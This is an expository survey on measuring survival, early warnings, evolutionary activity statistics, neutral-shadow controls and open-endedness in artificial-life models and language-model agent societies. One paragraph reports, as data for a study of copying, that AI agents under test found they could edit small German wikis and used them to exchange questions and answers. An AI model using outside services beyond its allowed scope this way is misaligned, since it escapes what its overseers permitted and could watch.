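| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Likewise, five collapses in five runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as low as 55 percent. Comparisons between conditions are also weak with so few runs. If all five populations survive in one condition and only two of five in another, a gap of that size would turn up about one time in six without any real difference. Adding more agents to each run does not solve this, because agents in one world share food, neighbors and rumors, so ten survivors in one town are closer to one observation than to ten.

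### Early warnings

Researchers would need fewer long runs if they could tell early on where a population was heading. Ecologists and climate scientists look for warning signs in the way a system fluctuates. Near some tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is known as critical slowing down. In the simplest model, a share φ of any deviation from the balance point remains at the next measurement, and new noise with variance σ² is added each time:

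variance = σ²/(1 − φ²)

The correlation between one measurement and the next, called autocorrelation, equals φ. As recovery slows, φ rises toward 1 and the variance increases.

Barandiaran and Egbert's cell has a tipping point of this kind, at a food level, F, of about 1.09. When F is 1.4, only about 4 percent of a small disturbance remains after one unit of time. When F is 1.1, the cell still has a stable living state, with A at 4, but 82 percent of the disturbance remains. If new noise arrived once per unit of time, the variance would be about three times as high as when F is 1.4. An observer could notice this increase while the cell was still alive and apparently stable, without knowing anything about its chemistry.

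The warning signs work only if the system hovers around a balance point that weakens gradually, and agent societies often don't meet these conditions. The GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World were never in balance, since their energy drained and they did not restore it. In TerraLingua's creativity runs, the founders would reach the end of their lifespan at step 100 regardless of earlier changes in the population count. A sudden shock, such as a fire that closes the only place to recharge, can also end a stable population with no slowing down beforehand. More variable news or weather could cause a false alarm, because it would raise the variance without bringing the society closer to collapse.

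Fifteen daily headcounts of ten agents are also too few and too coarse to show a trend in variance. Energy levels and credit balances, recorded at every step, would be more suitable.

Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds in their study diverged visibly within the first week and that the outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They conclude that predicting long-run outcomes from early data looks feasible. But the Grok world had died by day four and the GPT-5-mini world by day seven, so the first-week data for these two already includes the outcome and can't test whether early data predicts it.

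The cumulative number of crimes, which Akkil and colleagues use to show the divergence, is also a poor guide to survival, since the Gemini world had many crimes and still survived.

Another indicator might do better, but five worlds are too few to show that it does. An indicator unrelated to survival would have a one in five chance of separating the two dead worlds from the other three, by giving the dead worlds the two highest or two lowest scores. Akkil and colleagues track ten kinds of indicator besides population. If these were independent of one another and unrelated to survival, there would still be an 89 percent chance that at least one separated the worlds perfectly.

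The language model is also a confounder. Each single-model world behaved consistently across repeated runs, so anyone who knew which model was running could have predicted the outcome before the first day. Early data are useful only if they improve on that prediction. To test whether they do, researchers could run the mixed world many times, record how promptly each agent recharges during the first three days, and use this to predict how many agents will be alive on day 15. They would have to include only runs in which all ten agents were still alive on day three, and check the predictions on runs they had not used to choose the indicator.

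Recharging is a promising measure because it directly shows how close an agent is to the limit. Barandiaran and Egbert calculate something similar for their cell: the smallest steady increase in food that would return it to the viable region in time. For an agent in Emergence World, the equivalent would be the credits it still needs for its next recharge, compared with the hours of energy it has left. This margin can fall to zero without any unusual fluctuation, and an observer could read it from the logs on the second day.

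## How do activity statistics tell useful innovations from chance survivors?

An agent's margin of energy or credits shows how long it can stay alive, but not whether its society's inventions are useful. Inventions can survive by luck. Suppose that at every step, one random member of a population of 20 has a child and one random member dies, so the population stays the same size. A new variant that starts in one member and gives it no advantage still has a 1 in 20 chance of eventually spreading to every member. In a population of 10, the chance is 1 in 10. So an observer can't conclude that a phrase or recipe is useful just because every agent in a small society uses it.

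Evolutionary activity statistics distinguish useful innovations from chance survivors by recording how long each innovation lasts and comparing the record with one in which chance alone decides what survives. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard published the first versions in the early 1990s. Bedau, Snyder and Packard introduced the standard form in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998) to test whether artificial life programs evolve the way living things do.

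### Counting how long things last

A component is whatever unit the researcher tracks. It may be a gene, a genotype (an organism's full set of genes), a biological family or, in an agent society, an artifact. Identical copies share one counter. In the simplest version, the counter goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists, so a component's activity aᵢ is its age. Four statistics follow:

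- diversity D, the number of components present
- total cumulative activity, Σ aᵢ
- mean cumulative activity, Σ aᵢ / D
- new activity, the sum of aᵢ over the components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ ≤ a₁, divided by D

The lower threshold a₀ excludes components too young for their survival to be evidence of usefulness, and the upper threshold a₁ excludes those whose usefulness was established long ago. Suppose a world holds three artifacts of ages 10, 4 and 1, and the thresholds are 3 and 5. Diversity is 3, total activity is 15 and mean activity is 5. Only the artifact of age 4 lies between the thresholds, so new activity is 4/3. The table follows these artifacts for three more steps.

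| Step | Ages | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 4, 1 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 11, 5, 2 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 12, 6, 3 | 3 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 (an agent deletes the oldest) | 7, 4 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 | 2 |

Mean activity rises by one per step as long as nothing appears or disappears, so a rising mean is not evidence of invention. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, describe mean activity as a measure of extent, meaning how much lasting structure a system holds. New activity measures intensity, the rate at which new lasting structure arrives. A world can score high on one measure and zero on the other. New activity is also erratic when there are so few components, and it doubles in the last step of the example although nobody has invented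 anything.

### The neutral shadow

Bedau and colleagues estimate how much activity chance alone would produce by running a neutral shadow alongside the real simulation. They applied this method to Echo, a model ecosystem whose agents trade, fight and copy themselves. A shadow agent has only a genotype and times of birth, reproduction and death, with no location or need for food.

Whenever an agent is born in Echo, the program gives a child to a random shadow creature. The child inherits its parent's genotype unless it mutates, which happens at the same rate as in Echo. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, the program removes a random shadow creature. The two populations therefore have the same births, deaths and mutation rate, but what a genotype does cannot affect whether it survives in the shadow.

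The researchers also use the shadow to set the thresholds a₀ and a₁. They plot how often each activity value occurs among all the counter readings from each population. Low values are more common in the shadow and high values are more common in Echo, so the two curves cross. In one Echo run of five million time steps, they crossed at 210,000, and the researchers set a₀ to 170,000 and a₁ to 250,000. A reading at the crossing point is as likely to come from the shadow as from Echo, so reaching the window between the thresholds is weak evidence that a component is useful. The researchers therefore also subtract the shadow's activity from Echo's and interpret only the difference.

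A ratio makes different systems easier to compare. In a related paper, *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, Rechtsteiner and Bedau define

excess activity = (observed − neutral) / neutral

If mean activity is 5 in the real run and 2 in the shadow, the excess is (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5. They warn that a higher excess means that more of the components' persistence is due to whatever adaptive value they have, not that they have become better adapted.

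### Classes of dynamics

Bedau and colleagues sort systems by the long-term trends in these statistics. The table follows Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, which splits their third class into three. All activity figures are what remains after comparison with the shadow.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adaptive activity) | bounded | zero | zero | Echo without mutation; every neutral shadow |
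| 2 (bounded) | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3a (unbounded) | unbounded | positive | bounded | families in the fossil record |
| 3b (unbounded) | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |
| 3c (unbounded) | unbounded | positive | unbounded | none that researchers agree on |

A statistic counts as unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would never stop rising. A statistic counts as positive if its long-run average stays above zero. Both definitions refer to an infinite run, so classifying a statistic always requires extrapolating from a finite run.

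Later papers number the classes differently. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, by Standish, gives a four-class version that Bedau presented at the conference where the original paper appeared. It adds a class 2 for systems that keep their old components but produce no new ones, and it moves the old classes 2 and 3 up to 3 and 4. Ecolab, Standish's model of an evolving ecology, is in the new class 3 at moderate mutation rates. That class means bounded activity and corresponds to class 2 in the table above. The extra class would be useful for agent societies because it describes one kind of stagnation, in which agents keep using old artifacts and add no new ones. Channon's scheme puts such a society in class 1, together with societies in which nothing lasts.

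Echo never got beyond class 2. With no mutation, a single genotype fills the world and its age rises by one per step, but the same happens in the shadow, so the difference is zero. With a mutation rate near 1, almost every child has a new genotype, and no useful one survives long. Activity rose clearly above the shadow's only at mutation rates in between, when agents interacted often and their resources were taxed fairly heavily, and even then diversity stayed bounded.

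The fossil record gave a different result. Bedau and colleagues used one database of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and another of 3,358 families of marine animals, both starting about 540 million years ago. Diversity kept growing, new families kept appearing and mean activity stayed bounded. They had compared Echo with a shadow but did not do the same for the fossils. They argue that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a trace, so presence in the record is a sign of adaptive value. The record also contains more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

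Geography may also explain some of the rise in diversity. Standish estimates that splitting one supercontinent into six equal, isolated continents would multiply diversity by about 3.5. By the same logic, a researcher could raise the diversity of an agent society by separating its members, without making any of them more inventive.

### Geb, and how Channon repaired the test

Alastair Channon's Geb is a grid world for at most 400 agents. Each agent can turn, move, mate and kill, and has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genes. In 2001 Channon announced in *Passing the ALife test* that Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3 without human intervention.

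Channon used as components the growth rules that an agent actually uses, because whole genotypes change length and contain many stretches that have no effect. Channon also ignored the part of each rule in which mutations often make no difference. Otherwise, a mutation with no effect on the agent would have stopped one counter and started another at zero.

In a typical run of six million time steps and over 580 million births, mean activity grew much faster than in the shadow, and new components kept passing the threshold. Diversity could not grow without limit because Geb caps both the number of agents and the size of their networks, so the run belongs in class 3b. Seventeen of the 20 runs followed this pattern. Two others nearly died out, and in the remaining run a mutation seems to have left the only species unable to reproduce.

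Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. One is that, if diversity is bounded, a single component that lasts forever makes the mean activity grow forever. In a world with 50 components, if one has existed for a million steps and the others never get older than 100, the mean is at least 20,000 while the median is at most 100. Channon therefore proposed using the median. In the first Geb runs, median activity minus the shadow's appeared to be bounded, which would have overturned the result.

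The other weakness made that finding unreliable too. A shadow that evolves at random for millions of steps ends up with components quite unlike those in the real run, and its activity no longer shows what chance would do to the real ones. Channon's repair is to reset the shadow to the real population every 1,000 steps and apply random selection only until the next reset. The comparison then takes place separately for each component:

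normalized increment = (1 if the component exists in the real run, otherwise 0) − (1 if it exists in the shadow, otherwise 0)

A component gains a point when it survives in the real run but would have been lost under random selection. It loses a point in the opposite case, and its score doesn't change when it survives in both. A useless component's score is equally likely to rise or fall, so the lowest score in a run indicates how far chance alone can move a score. No component in the 20 new runs fell below −30, and Channon counted a component as adaptive once it reached +30.

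Under this stricter test, a typical Geb run of about eight million steps still showed rising median activity and positive new activity. Five of the 20 runs failed, three through near-extinction and two because the only species stopped reproducing. Geb's results are good evidence of sustained adaptive activity, though they cannot establish that it would continue forever. Channon also cannot say what the later innovations do, because the networks become too complicated to understand. Researchers who study language model agents can work this out more easily, because they can read most of what the agents produce.

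### Attempts to pass with trivial systems

A good test should be hard for a plainly uncreative system to pass. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of very simple models to see how little a system needs to pass. In one, parasites spread across a grid of unchanging hosts. Each parasite and host is a string of 32 bits, and a parasite can displace a neighbor if it matches the host at least as well as the neighbor does. Diversity and mean activity grew, and new activity stayed positive. Maley concluded that the model shows unbounded evolutionary activity and that open-ended evolution must therefore require something more.

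Channon rejects the claim, with good reason. The model produced less new activity than its own shadow, and Maley stopped the runs when half the grid was full. Maley argues that a growing world is the right comparison because life on Earth has not filled its space yet either. Maley also expects the model to overtake its shadow in a larger world, but this is only a forecast. The same problem would arise if researchers stopped an agent society during its first, busiest days.

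Stout and Spector later made a more systematic attempt. According to Channon, they designed several "intuitively unlife-like" systems and tried to get them into class 3 under the repaired test, but none succeeded. With simple rules for what counts as success, the systems either lost their innovations or stopped producing new ones. This makes the test more credible, although the systems had no built-in supply of novelty. A language model can produce new text indefinitely, so in an agent society the only difficult requirement is that useful innovations last.

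*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that classifying a system as open-ended, as this test does, does not explain how it became so. Other researchers measure continuing change differently, for example with the MODES toolbox by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues.

### Patents

Culture has no genes, but people copy and build on earlier inventions, and patents cite those inventions. Buchanan, Packard and Bedau (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Culture as Reflected in Patent Records*, analyzed more than three million US patents from 1976 to 2009. A patent stays in the record permanently, so its age would not indicate its value. They therefore measured use, adding one to a patent's activity each time a later patent cited it.

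The shadow model keeps the date of every new patent and the number of citations it makes, but picks the cited patents at random, with equal probability, from all earlier ones. The most cited real patents received orders of magnitude more citations than any shadow patent. These patents covered inkjet printing, stents (small tubes that hold arteries open), and a method of copying DNA.

Raw citation counts can mislead, so Buchanan and colleagues made several corrections. They gave later citations less weight, because later patents cite about three times as many others as early ones do. They also counted a citation between two patents with the same owner as a quarter of a citation. Many inkjet patents then fell sharply in the ranking, because most belonged to Canon, which had cited its own work heavily. But inkjet printing remained among the leading technologies.

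Even with these corrections, the comparison with the shadow rules out only the idea that inventors cite at random from the whole archive. A more plausible kind of luck is that inventors cite what others have cited, so that an early lead grows. Bentley (2004) argues that such copying, with no regard to value, can explain the very uneven popularity of first names, pottery decorations and patents. The large gap between real and shadow patents therefore doesn't prove that the most cited patents were better.

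### Artifacts, phrases, tools and norms

No arXiv preprint seems to have applied evolutionary activity statistics to a society of language model agents. Researchers would have to adapt the method, starting by choosing what to count as a component.

| Component | An agent uses it by | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | reading, revising or citing it | logs identify each one | a revised artifact may or may not be a new one |
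| Phrase | writing it | there are plenty of data | agents may produce it independently |
| Tool | running it | its effect can be checked | agents make few of them |
| Norm | citing, obeying or enforcing it | it bears directly on conduct | agents may comply by coincidence |

Counting presence works badly for anything that agents rarely delete. Suppose agents write one file per time step and never remove any. After 3,000 steps, diversity is 3,000 and mean activity is about 1,500, and both keep rising even if no agent has opened a file. Subtracting a shadow does not help, because with no deletions to reassign at random, every shadow file also lasts forever, and the difference is zero for useful and useless files alike.

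The counter should therefore go up only when an agent uses the component, as it does for patents. Researchers also need to decide whose use counts and when a component drops out of the diversity count, such as after 100 steps without use. An agent that rereads its own notes at every step resembles Canon citing its own patents, so those rereadings should count for less or not at all. If the harness inserts a document into every prompt, a programmer has chosen the reading for the agent, so only a later action based on the document should count.

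Revision causes the same problem as harmless mutations in Geb. If the software treats a recipe as a new file each time an agent corrects its spelling, a recipe in constant use will look like a series of short-lived ones. In the original method, offspring inherit their parents' counters, so a revised file could keep the count of the file it came from. For phrases, researchers would have to group different wordings of the same idea. Grouping too loosely merges distinct ideas and lowers measured diversity, while grouping too strictly splits one idea into several and lowers its activity. Researchers should choose the grouping rule before looking at the results, then check whether a stricter or looser one changes the conclusion.

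Tools are the most attractive choice in principle because one can test whether a tool does its job. But the surviving populations in Emergence World made only two new tools, too few to detect a trend with any statistic.

Any list of components also misses whatever the researcher did not think of, which Bedau and colleagues call the emergence problem. If agents invented insurance, a program that counts recipes would miss it. Bedau and colleagues expect major innovations to leave traces at other levels, so tracking several kinds of component would give some protection. Insurance would probably show up as new phrases and documents.

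Most agent societies have run for too short a time to classify. Even in simulations of up to 50 million steps, Rechtsteiner and Bedau found that the length of the run limited mean activity, because no genotype can be older than the simulation. For runs of a few thousand steps, it is more useful to compare a society with its controls over the same period.

### A shadow for copying

In an agent society, the events to randomize are acts of copying and use rather than births and deaths. The researcher first needs a log of when each component appeared, when an agent used one, and which ones that agent could see at the time. The shadow keeps all these times, but at each use a program replaces the component the agent chose with a random one from those the agent could see. No language model has to run again, because the shadow uses only the components' labels.

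How likely chance is to produce a heavily used artifact depends greatly on the rule for the random choice. Suppose agents choose among four artifacts 12 times and pick the same one nine times. If every artifact is equally likely each time, the chance that any one of them gets nine or more uses is about 1 in 640. If agents instead choose in proportion to earlier uses, counting an artifact's creation as its first use, the chance is about 18 percent, even though no artifact is better than the others.

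Real agents seem to behave more like the second case. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that OpenAI was testing in May and June 2026. The agents had found they could edit some small German wikis and used them to exchange questions and answers. The analysis covers 1,201 usernames. When an agent added to a page it had not edited before, its chance of choosing a given page was close to that page's share of the latest 100 edits.

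De Marzo and colleagues then simulated newcomers who either create a page, 26 percent of the time, or pick a random line from the last 100 edits. They took the 26 percent directly from the data rather than fitting it to the outcome. In the simulation, 8.4 percent of pages attracted at least ten usernames and 0.5 percent attracted at least 40, compared with 9.7 and 0.7 percent in the real data. The model doesn't represent how helpful a page is. So a page that dozens of agents use may simply have been visible at the right moment, and anyone comparing it against a shadow with equal probabilities would wrongly credit it with merit.

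Usefulness may still have played a part despite the close fit, because selection could produce a similar spread of popularity. The researchers did not compare pages with right answers to pages with wrong ones. They also had to reconstruct what agents could see, because the logs do not record what the agents read. Simulated societies have an advantage here, since the harness can save every prompt.

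A shadow based on proportional copying conflicts with Channon's resets. Right after a reset, the shadow has the same popular tools as the real society, and copying will on average keep them just as popular. A tool that everyone uses because it works would then gain no points. Letting the shadow run longer between resets reduces this problem but brings back the drift that Channon wanted to avoid. It may be better for researchers to secretly break a popular tool and see whether agents abandon it. If agents keep using it at the same rate, its popularity was probably due to habit.

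### Agents without contact

A shadow of copying is based on the assumption that an agent that writes the same thing as an earlier agent has copied it. But agents that share a language model often write the same thing independently, as when the language model Suzuki and Arita used kept giving the same variation on a word. Such a phrase would appear in the log to spread from agent to agent, while uses in the shadow would be scattered over many phrases. A phrase that the model tends to produce would then be mistaken for a successful innovation.

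The remedy is a second control in which the same agents face the same world but never see one another's messages or artifacts. Suppose agents use a phrase 60 times in the connected society and 50 times in the isolated one. Contact explains at most about ten of the uses, and only those need to be compared with the shadow. Both counts vary by chance, so each society needs to be run several times.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated something similar without a separate experiment. For pairs of competing forms, such as two ways of writing a number, they modeled the probability that an agent writes form A as

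P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of A among the examples the agent can see. The two constants, called floors, are the probabilities of writing A or B out of habit, whatever is on the page. Together the floors averaged 0.28 for habits such as capitalization, but only 0.09 for names that agents had coined on the wiki.

Even small floors can determine which form wins. If the floors are μ_A = 0.20 and μ_B = 0.05, agents who see both forms equally often choose A 57.5 percent of the time. Their choices become the examples the next agents see, and the share of A moves on average toward 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent. Form A wins in most such societies even though it is no more useful than B.

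A model's habits also affect how it alters what it copies. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, a language model rewrites the prompts of successful agents to create new ones. When the market rewarded accuracy, the share of correct answers to arithmetic problems rose from 37 to 94 percent. The share also rose from 38 to 67 percent in the neutral runs, where the program removed agents and chose parents at random, though that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.117 after adjustment for multiple tests). If it is real, the model tends to write prompts that encourage more careful work, and selection caused only part of the improvement.

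It is uncertain how large a part this played, because the neutral runs replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. The neutral prompts were therefore rewritten more often, so any habit of the model had more chances to affect them. A proper shadow would have removed agents at the same times as the market run.

Isolating agents from each other's messages also shortens their prompts and gives them fewer occasions to write, so they may use a phrase less often for reasons unrelated to copying. An experimenter can avoid this by giving each agent messages of the same length and kind from a different run. The agents then have as much to read and answer as before, but nothing they write can reach the others. Phrases that still appear everywhere in several such runs most likely come from the model, unless the borrowed messages contain them too.

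## How can continuing novelty be measured?

Activity statistics count a society's useful tools even if it has stopped inventing new ones. Researchers who study open-endedness also want to know whether new tools keep appearing and whether they build on old ones. Simply counting new things does not work for language model agents, because hardly any of the new text they produce matters.

### Four measures and a filter

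In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) propose measures of change, novelty, complexity and ecology. They designed the measures to compare systems or settings, because they think it is unproductive to classify systems as open-ended or not.

All four measures start with a persistence filter, which needs only a record of what descends from what. A researcher marks every component present at some moment and lets the marks pass to descendants for t generations. The components whose marks remain at the end count as persistent, and the researcher ignores the rest. This is much easier than building a neutral shadow but less strict, because a useless component can have descendants through luck.

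Let F be the current set of persistent components, F′ the set at the previous measurement, and S the set of all components that passed the filter at any earlier measurement. Then:

- change = the number of components in F that are not in F′
- novelty = the number of components in F that are not in S
- complexity = the highest number of informative sites in any component in F
- ecology = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summed over the components c in F

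A site is one element of a genome, such as an instruction in a program. It is informative if deleting it or replacing it with a blank lowers fitness. P(c) is the share of the persistent population that belongs to component c.

Suppose the previous set F′ is {a, b}, the set S of everything seen before now is {a, b, c}, and the current set F is {b, c, d}. Change is 2, because c and d are in F but not in F′. Novelty is 1, because c had appeared before and only d is new. If b, c and d have 5, 9 and 7 informative sites, complexity is 9, the highest of the three.

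The ecology formula is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety from information theory. If b makes up half of the population and c and d a quarter each, it gives

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

Ecology is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a randomly drawn member. Asking "Is it b?" is enough in half of the cases, and the other half need one more question, so ecology is 1.5 bits. If b made up 98 percent and the other two components 1 percent each, ecology would drop to 0.16 bits, although the list of components would be the same.

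Comparing change with novelty reveals cycling. A society that keeps switching between two old constitutions shows change at every switch but no novelty.

Dolson and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the measures on populations of 200 strings of 20 bits. In the basic version, change and novelty both fell to about zero. When strings lost fitness for resembling one another, change and ecology stayed higher but novelty did not, presumably because the population was switching among strings it had already found. Only a high mutation rate kept producing new strings until the end of the runs, and it lowered complexity. Relying on any one measure would have led to a wrong conclusion about at least one of these populations.

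The high mutation rate also exposed a weakness of the filter. Some new lines survived longer than t generations by chance and passed the filter, so part of the continuing novelty was noise.

To apply the complexity measure to an agent society, researchers would delete parts of an artifact and check whether its readers do worse. A recipe with ten steps, four of which agents can skip without loss, would score six. The test misses duplicated information. If two sentences give the same warning, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so neither counts, even if agents would die without the warning. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for genomes, where testing every combination of sites would take too much computing.

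### How many generations are enough?

A longer wait excludes more of the lineages that have survived only by chance. In a well-mixed population of N members that reproduce at random, it takes roughly 2N generations for all but one lineage to die out. For 20 members, the number of founders in *TerraLingua*, that is about 40 generations. A *TerraLingua* run lasts at most 3,000 steps, enough for only 30 full lifespans of 100 steps.

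A generation can be shorter than a lifespan because agents may have children long before they die. The table shows how much difference this makes. The second column comes from a standard model in which each agent's parent is a random member of the previous generation.

| Generations waited | Lines left by luck, out of 20 | Steps needed if parents average 25 steps of age | Steps needed if parents average 100 steps of age |
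|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 3.5 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 20 | about 2 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 40 | about 1.4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Dolson and colleagues found that waiting N generations for a population of N was usually enough in Avida, a world of self-copying programs, where selection removes weak lines faster than chance would. For 20 agents, that means 20 generations. But the filter's wait has to be much shorter than the run to show a trend. If the wait is 1,000 steps, a run of 3,000 steps yields only three separate sets of persistent components, which give two measurements of change. TerraLingua's core runs lasted 1,671 steps on average, long enough for one full wait. The creativity runs lasted 108 steps, which is too short for one.

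Tracking artifacts instead of agents gives shorter generations, since an agent can revise a text a moment after another agent wrote it. But it creates a different problem, because a text can draw on several earlier ones. Suppose each new artifact draws on two random predecessors and the number of artifacts per generation stays constant. Each artifact then has two direct descendants on average, and the extinction formula for branching processes gives its line about a 20 percent chance of dying out. The filter would therefore keep about 80 percent of artifacts, however useless they were. Researchers could avoid this by counting only each artifact's most important ancestor, if they can identify it.

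### Rival accounts of open-endedness

MODES rests on the assumption that change, novelty, complexity and ecology are what matter, but researchers do not agree on this. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, found four kinds of definition in the literature: endless novelty, unbounded evolution, endless growth in complexity, and open-endedness as the essence of life. They conclude that continual novelty is necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, while continual growth in complexity is sufficient but not necessary.

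Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley asked in 2014 what a world needs in order to be open-ended. They proposed four conditions:

- individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce
- new types of individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion
- individuals must decide for themselves how they interact with the world
- there must be no built-in limit on how large and complex individuals can become

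Soros tested the first three conditions in Chromaria, a world of colorful circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their own colors. A circle that settles becomes part of the environment and so changes which places suit later circles. Dolson and colleagues report that Soros removed the conditions in control runs and found strong evidence that change and novelty need all three.

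*TerraLingua* says its design mirrors the four conditions, but it is doubtful that the design meets the one about new ways to reproduce. An agent needs 50 units of energy to have a child, and it gets them from food or from other agents. An artifact may help it find food or persuade a neighbor to give it energy, but no artifact can grow or store food, because artifacts are only text. The paper acknowledges that this limits open-endedness to what agents think and communicate.

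Edward Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer in a 2024 position paper, *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. The observer sees the first t artifacts in a sequence and tries to predict a later artifact T. The sequence is novel if, for any fixed t, there are always later artifacts with a larger expected prediction error. It is learnable if, for any fixed T, the expected error shrinks as t grows. An open-ended system has to satisfy both conditions.

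For example, an observer that has seen 10 artifacts might predict the 20th with an error of 4 and the 30th with an error of 7. If seeing five more artifacts reduces the error for the 20th to 2, this part of the sequence fits the definition. A repeating loop is learnable but stops being novel. Television static is neither novel nor learnable once the observer knows the overall distribution of dots, because the error doesn't grow for later frames or shrink as the observer sees more frames.

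This definition handles noise well, but what counts as novel under it depends on the observer. A language model trained on thousands of human constitutions may predict one written by agents quite well, even though nothing like it has existed in their world before. Researchers who use the definition must therefore specify the observer and let it learn during the run.

Other researchers have used foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to search for novelty. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used one to automate the search for artificial life. An image model converts successive pictures of a simulation into lists of numbers, and the search favors simulations whose lists keep differing from all their earlier ones. In the OMNI system, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, a language model instead picks the tasks that an agent would find interesting to learn next. *TerraLingua* objects that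 such methods build the researcher's agenda into the system. Their results are also poor evidence of open-endedness if the same model guides the search and scores the outcome, because the search has then selected for whatever that model rates highly.

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* proposes a measure called Omega that needs neither an observer nor a list of components. A Boolean network is a set of switches, each of which turns on or off depending on the states of others. With fixed rules, the network sooner or later repeats a cycle of states. If cycle j has kⱼ states and the network spends dⱼ steps in it during a run of T steps, then

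Ω = limit of (1/T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ as T grows without bound

A network that stays in one cycle scores zero, and so does pure noise. If every step brings a new state, each state counts as a cycle of length 1 that lasts one step, so the sum is T, and T/T² shrinks to zero as T grows.

Every finite network's score approaches zero as T grows. The times dⱼ add up to at most T, and a network of N switches has no cycle longer than 2^N states. The sum is therefore at most 2^N × T, and dividing by T² leaves 2^N/T, which shrinks to zero. The positive scores in the paper come from runs of a million steps, and over a finite run long cycles raise the score more than new ones do. In a run of 1,000 steps, one cycle of 500 states that occurs twice gives 0.5, while ten different cycles of 50 states, lasting 100 steps each, give 0.05.

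The paper tests Omega only on random Boolean networks. To use it on agents, a researcher would first have to decide which situations count as the same state, for instance by labeling each day with its main topic of conversation. A society that kept repeating the same long list of topics could then get a high score, though most observers would call it stagnant.

### Novelty and lineage in TerraLingua

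*TerraLingua* applies several of these ideas to the texts, or artifacts, that its agents wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each new artifact with all earlier ones from the same run and rated its novelty from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged five such ratings. They classed averages above 4.2 as high novelty and averages above 3 and up to 4.2 as medium. Their complexity score combines four properties of the text itself, such as how rare its words are.

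| Condition | High novelty | Medium novelty | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.68 |
| Creativity prompt | 0.19% | 0.21% | 0.73 |
| Abundant food | 1.06% | 0.53% | 0.63 |
| Artifacts cost energy | 0.98% | 0.78% | 0.60 |
| Artifacts unreadable | 0.12% | not given | 0.60 |

Most artifacts scored exactly zero. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at the start of one run, when there was nothing to compare it with. A sign claiming an area and threatening trespassers scored 4.8 at step 4, and a reminder to record hazards near food scored 0.4 at step 36.

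The share of highly novel artifacts was about five times as high with abundant food as in the core condition, but this may reflect shorter runs rather than more inventive agents. The share falls as a run goes on because more themes are already taken. The abundant-food populations died out much sooner, and each agent made fewer artifacts (3.70, compared with 5.31). If new agents appeared at the same rate in both conditions, a core run would contain nearly six times as many artifacts as an abundant-food run, and both would have produced about the same number of highly novel ones.

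The figures for the creativity prompt are even less informative. Each population died out soon after its 20 founders did, and agents made 9.62 artifacts each on average, so the five runs together produced about 1,000 artifacts. The 0.19 percent is therefore about two artifacts, unless revised versions count separately.

*TerraLingua* requires new artifacts to persist, form deep lineages and become more complex, because meaningless variation can also look new. Researchers on machine curiosity call this the noisy TV problem. A learning agent rewarded for seeing unexpected things may keep watching television static, since every frame is unexpected. Similarly, random strings of letters in an agent society would be unlike anything that came before.

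To trace lineages, the researchers gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, what an artifact's maker had seen, remembered and thought at the time. The model picked likely ancestors from a list and gave each a confidence score, and the researchers counted only links that scored at least 0.7. The depth of an artifact is the length of its longest chain of ancestors. The last column of the table shows the average maximum depth divided by the average duration of the runs.

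| Condition | Average maximum depth | Mean duration (steps) | Depth gained per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long memory | 200 | 755.2 | 26.5 |
| Core | 175 | 1,671.4 | 10.5 |
| No motivation | 152 | 1,589.8 | 9.6 |
| Abundant food | 102 | 418.6 | 24.4 |
| Artifacts unreadable | 51 | 2,250.6 | 2.3 |

The paper contrasts the core condition's chain depth of 175 with the 102 under abundant food, and concludes that well-fed agents produced novelty but rarely built on earlier work. The last column, however, shows that chains under abundant food grew more than twice as fast as in the core condition, so they were probably shorter because the populations died out early. These growth rates are crude, since each divides one average by another, and chains may grow fastest at the start. A fairer test would compare depths at the same step, say step 300, using only runs that lasted that long.

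In the baseline runs, where artifacts were unreadable, the longest chain still averaged 51 links. Those must come from agents' memories and messages, or from mistakes by the model that inferred the links. Some of the depth in the other conditions probably has the same origins. But the chains in the core runs were more than three times as long and formed in less time, which is good evidence that access to artifacts led agents to build on them.

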